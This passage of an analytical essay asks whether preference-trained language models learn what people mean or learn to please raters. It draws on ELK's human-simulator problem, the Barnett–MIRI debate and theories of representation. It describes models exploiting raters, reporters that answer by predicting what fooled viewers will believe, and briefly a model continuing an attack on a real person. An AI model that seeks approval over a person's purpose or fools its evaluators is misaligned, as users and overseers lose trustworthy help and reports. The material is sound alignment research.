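The usual reply is that predicting a rater is more complex than doing what the person asked. In the reasoning Christiano and colleagues set out, a human simulator has to contain a model of how people draw conclusions, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary from the AI's concepts to human ones. A training method that favours simple solutions might therefore produce the translator.

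Simplicity could even outweigh the raters' mistakes. Let $\Delta C$ be the extra complexity of the approval policy, in the same units as the loss, and let $k$ be the number of mistakes. In the example above, each mistake costs the meaning policy 4 units, so meaning wins only if

$$\Delta C > 4k$$

With 20 mistakes, the approval policy would have to be at least 80 units more complex. With 33,000 comparisons and the same rate of mistakes, it would have to be at least 2,640 units more complex. More data increases the penalty for disagreeing with the raters without changing the advantage of simplicity.

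Only predictable mistakes count towards $k$, since no policy can predict random ones. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers therefore does not show how large $k$ was. But the model's refusal to say what a cannonball does to a pumpkin suggests that the labellers had some predictable preferences that training could exploit.

Christiano and colleagues also doubt that the translator will always be simpler than the human simulator. The simulator's size depends only on how complicated human reasoning is, but a translator may have to grow with the AI. If an AI represented a room as a collection of atoms, a translator that reported how many people were in it would have to work up from atoms to molecules, then to objects, then to people. At some point, imitating a human observer could be simpler than translating.

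A preference for fast solutions has a similar problem. The translator can save computation by reusing work the predictor has already done. But if the training questions are easy enough for the simulated human, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, while the translator may need more as the AI gets larger. The researchers found this counterexample less decisive than the one about simplicity, and thought a well-chosen set of hard questions might still favour the translator.

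They also considered penalising a reporter that waits for the finished video, since a translator should need only the information about the diamond. This proposal fails if a thief tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. Viewers are then certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it may still be stolen. A reporter can therefore answer early by predicting what viewers will believe.

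The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a comparable failure. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the details of the predictor's state. A human simulator can earn this reward by using those details as random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

These worst-case arguments are designed to show that a training method could fail, and they don't establish how often it would. Christiano put the chance that the problem has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the three researchers wrote that it was no longer clear whether there was any fundamental difficulty.

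Language models complicate the comparison in two ways. First, the evidence that they share concepts between languages and represent common tasks compactly suggests that their concepts sometimes match human ones, so a translator might need only a short mapping between the two. This is the findings' most useful contribution to premise 4. Second, a base model has been trained on a vast amount of text in which people praise, correct and criticise one another, so it may already contain much of what a human simulator needs.

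In the discussion that followed an essay by Matthew Barnett, *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), one participant argued that the complexity of a goal matters only relative to what the system already knows about the world. If $W$ is the model's knowledge and $K$ measures complexity, premise 4 requires

$$K(\text{meaning} \mid W) < K(\text{approval} \mid W)$$

Both quantities would be enormous for a system built from scratch, but they might be small for a pretrained language model, because the ideas of "what this person wants" and "what a reader would like" already appear throughout its training text. Even if the approval policy is more complex in general, it may not be more complex for such a model.

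During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT's developers penalized the model for drifting from the fine-tuned model, but this penalty does little to separate the two policies either. It measures changes in the model's outputs, and the two policies in the example give the same answer in 980 of 1,000 cases. In the other 20, the penalty would help a little if the fine-tuned model already tended to write *gouttière* after a mention of a roof.

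So premise 4 remains open. Training might also produce a model that follows the person's meaning in most cases but the rater's taste in a few where the two predictably differ.

### Knowing what someone wants and wanting it

A model could represent a person's purpose perfectly and still act on some other goal, just as a fraudster may understand exactly what a victim hopes for and use that knowledge to take the victim's money. People who worry about AI risk often express this idea with the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care".

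*Eliciting latent knowledge* gives informal criteria for saying that a model knows something. Two of them are that some part of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking helps the model do well at its training task. A model could meet both criteria for knowing what a person wants, whether it used that knowledge to help the person or only to please a rater.

*Representation in large language models* makes a similar point with a map of Toronto. Someone who lines up the map with a compass will reliably reach their destination, and someone who lines it up backwards will reliably get lost. Both people have the same map but follow different procedures for using it.

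Barnett argues that current models do more than understand instructions. He was responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that advanced AI would be hard to control. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett replies that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what people intended instead of following their words literally. He adds that, when asked, it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person.

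Barnett thinks it matters that GPT-4 gives people answers they can read and use, because a model that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. But he explicitly does not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values. His evidence supports premises 1 and 3 and shows that the model's knowledge affects what it does, but it doesn't show which policy connects that knowledge to its behavior.

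The replies focused on this gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting whether a person would give something a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. He thought the difficulty was getting what people want into the AI's preferences, which is separate from getting it into the AI's predictions. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, doubted that the institute had ever considered a readable description of human values an important part of the problem.

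Another critic compared GPT-4 to a telephone. A very short program could call a random number and ask whoever answered what was good, the critic argued, but this would not make a powerful AI act on the advice. Barnett's defenders objected that, unlike the stranger's advice, a language model's knowledge of what people want could be part of the same system that makes the decisions, with full access to the context.

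Research on task representations gives the defenders some support. The swaps that Lindsey and colleagues made inside Claude suggest that a model's understanding of a task helps produce its answer. This makes it easier for training to connect knowledge to behaviour, but it does not determine whether training connects the behaviour to the person's purpose or to the rater's approval.

One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not hold them. Pointing out that developers trained it to predict text is not enough, because we can infer little about a model's mechanisms from its training objective. A sceptic replied that a language model outputs only a probability distribution over the next token, and that any goals might belong to the larger program that runs the model repeatedly and acts on what it writes. This objection is reasonable for base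 models but less convincing for a model that has learned through reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks, since that training has shaped how its outputs work together over many steps.

Vojta Kovarik, another participant, proposed treating care as a matter of degree. He thought that language models already cared about people's preferences, but not robustly. To do so robustly, a model would have to:

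- have no competing concerns, such as predicting text accurately
- generalise correctly, without merely seeking approval
- keep doing so when it has much more power to pursue its goals

This fits the evidence better than a yes or no answer, because modern models usually do what people mean in everyday requests, but Mythos 5 continued its attack after it could describe the target as a real person.

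Barnett also points out that the slogan about the genie originally concerned a different kind of machine. On his reading, Bensinger was warning about an AI that would care too much about the exact goal its programmers had written and would pursue it against their intentions. Nobody writes an explicit goal into a language model, so if its aims differ from what people want, the cause is probably what training rewarded. The slogan's distinction between knowing and wanting still holds, but any reason to expect the two to diverge in a language model has to come from the ratings or some other part of training.

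### Can a mapping between words carry a purpose?

Most function vectors turn one word into another, such as "big" into "small". A person's purpose concerns what happens in the world, and people usually leave most of it unstated.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an Outcome Pump, a machine that makes a specified outcome come true. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the machine to move her far from the building's centre. The machine could do this but kill her or leave her badly burned. To prevent such results, the person tells the machine to avoid any future in which someone presses a regret button. A burning beam then kills the person before they can reach the button. This outcome scores well by the stated rule but is nothing like what the person wanted.

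The vector for translating English into French specifies an operation but not the purpose behind it.

The best reply is that training on words can give a model states that concern something other than words. Beckmann and Queloz describe three kinds of understanding that research on model internals has begun to find:

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | One feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to several languages and to pictures |
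| State of the world | Things with facts about them, including facts that change | An internal record of the pieces on a game board |
| Principled | Many facts with the rule behind them | A general method for addition |

Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its training data included no pictures of the board and no rules. Researchers could still read the state of all 64 squares from its activations with simple probes, once they labeled each piece "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When they changed the model's internal record of a piece, the model began to suggest moves that were legal only on the altered board. The model had formed a representation of the board, which its training data never described directly, and used it to choose moves.

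Like the Othello board, a speaker's purpose does not appear in full in the text, but it helps explain why the speaker chose those words, so a model that tracked it would predict the next words better. This is the strongest reason to accept premise 1. But each of the board's 64 squares has only three possible states, and the list of moves determines all of them. People's purposes have no fixed list of possibilities, and a short request often leaves them uncertain.

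A small model that learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers gives an example of principled understanding. On this circle, 55 + 71 = 13 because counting starts again from 0 after 112. The model first memorised the training examples, then developed a general method that treats each number as an angle and adds the angles, which let it solve examples it had never seen. If a model had learned a comparable principle for instructions, such as "find out what the person is trying to achieve", the same mechanism should support many different requests. Sun and colleagues found only a small overlap between formatting instructions, which counts against this, although a model might handle richer requests differently.

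### When a state stands for what is meant

Claiming that a model represents a speaker's meaning requires an account of what makes an internal state stand for one thing and not another. A state does not stand for something merely because it carries information about it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any system having to interpret them.

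Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property.

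Error matters because people often use representations to explain a model's failures. If a model wrongly calls a sentence ungrammatical, it may have mistaken a noun for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the model has a state that represents parts of speech and can represent them incorrectly.

For simple tasks, function vectors come close to meeting the criteria. They carry information about the task, and inserting or removing them changes the output. They can also misrepresent the task, as a prompt might ask for a synonym while the model's internal state represents giving an opposite.

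The criteria are harder to apply when an internal state could represent either "what the speaker means" or "what a rater would approve". A state that tracked approval perfectly would also match the speaker's meaning in 980 of the earlier 1,000 comparisons, so a probe trained to read the meaning from it could reach 98% accuracy. Removing the state would make the model worse at satisfying the speaker, which would look like evidence that the model uses the speaker's meaning.

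Only the 20 conflicting cases distinguish the two interpretations. If the state stands for the speaker's meaning, it is wrong whenever it leads to *caniveau*, but if it stands for approval, it is always right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, from Jerry Fodor's work on how a state can stand for one thing when other things also cause it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to solve it.

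More data about the model's activations would not automatically settle whether these findings show learned intent. *Use and usability* explains that researchers often need to assume what a system's task is before they can call a state mistaken. For example, responding to a face-like object is an error if the brain's task is to find faces, but correct if its task is to detect a certain arrangement of shapes. Harding handles this by specifying a task together with a measure of how good each output is. This works well for judging grammar, but the dispute about learned intent is over which measure the model has learned.

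States that describe the world also differ from states that direct action. A map should match the city, while a shopping list specifies what should go in the basket. *Representation in large language models* restricts its definition to descriptive states, so a state can meet all the paper's conditions without being a goal.

Function vectors seem to combine the two roles, recording which task the examples show and making the model carry it out. One could reasonably call such a vector a goal for the next word or two. Claim 4 concerns the broader question of what determines the goal when the literal request, the person's purpose and the rater's taste conflict.

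### Many mechanisms at once

The argument for learned intent also assumes that a model has one policy. Beckmann and Queloz give reasons to doubt this, describing language models as a "motley mix" of sophisticated and crude mechanisms that work in parallel with little central control.

Even a simple sum can involve several mechanisms. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is near 92, while others determine that it ends in 5 or in 95. Together they produce 95. Mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of an argument, alongside others that respond to whether its content is plausible. These can override the logical circuit, so the model may reject a valid argument because its premises sound absurd.

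Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT also relies less on its record of the board. One hypothesis is that simpler rules of thumb work well enough when few moves remain. A model may therefore not always use a good representation, even on the task where researchers found it.

The same could be true of a representation of what someone means. In the request about the gutter, one mechanism might favour *gouttière* because the person mentioned a roof, another might favour the more common translation, and a third might favour the kind of answer that raters liked. The person would get the right word if the combined effect favoured it. There might then be no single answer to which of these the model "really" aimed at.

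People also rely on shortcuts, and we still say they have intentions. Beckmann and Queloz respond that people can notice when a shortcut has failed and override it with a more general principle, whereas language models show only early and scattered signs of such control. Much of their evidence comes from small or older models answering in a single step, so models that reason at length before acting may have more of this control.

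### How the verdict depends on the account of intent

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat representation as a first step towards deciding whether a language model has beliefs and desires. They find strong evidence that models represent the world, but what more an aim requires depends on the theory. Three accounts lead to different verdicts on claim 4:

| What an aim is | What claim 4 requires | Verdict on the present evidence |
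|---|---|---|
| A pattern in behaviour | Treating the model as aiming at the person's meaning predicts what it does better than the alternatives | True for many requests, false or doubtful where meaning conflicts with other pressures |
| An inner goal state | A state stands for what the person means and guides the model's actions towards it | Not shown |
| A function acquired in training | Training preserved the behaviour because it matched what people meant | Unsettled |

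The philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of the view that intent is a pattern in behaviour. On his account, a system has an aim if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with that aim, whatever its internal structure. This makes claim 4 easier to support, since people routinely predict a chatbot's answers by asking what would satisfy the request.

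However, assuming that the chatbot seeks approval predicts its behavior just as well in those cases. The two predictions differ when a rater would be fooled, or when the person's purpose gets in the way of finishing the task. The model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit its raters would be easier to predict by assuming that it seeks approval. On Dennett's account, the same model could count as aiming at what people mean when it answers questions and at completing the task when it works alone for hours.

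On a stricter view, an aim is an internal state, and behaviour is only evidence of it. *Representation in large language models* borrows an example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many different routes. Assuming that the squirrel represents its goal and its surroundings explains all the routes, while a description of its muscles and nerves would have to explain each one separately. To support claim 4 in this way, researchers would have to find a state that represents the person's purpose and guides the model towards it by whatever route is available. Task vectors don't meet that standard, because they select an operation such as translation and leave open why the model performs it. Even finding such a state would not settle how the model behaves in general, because another mechanism could override it.

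On the third account, a thing's function depends on its history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping it. Beckmann and Queloz cite philosophers who argue that training similarly gives a model's internal states functions by preserving the states that improve performance. For preference training, this account seems at first to favour approval, because the training process responds only to ratings and the scores derived from them.

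But labellers usually approved an answer because it was what the person wanted. If that match explains why training preserved a mechanism, one could say that the mechanism's function is to find out what people mean, and that approval was only the means by which training selected it. Where labellers were wrong, their approval explains the mechanism's preservation instead. Harding also points out that pretraining and fine-tuning have different objectives, and it is unclear which of them gives a state its function. A task representation that formed in pretraining may have been useful first for predicting text, then for imitating good answers, and finally for earning high scores.
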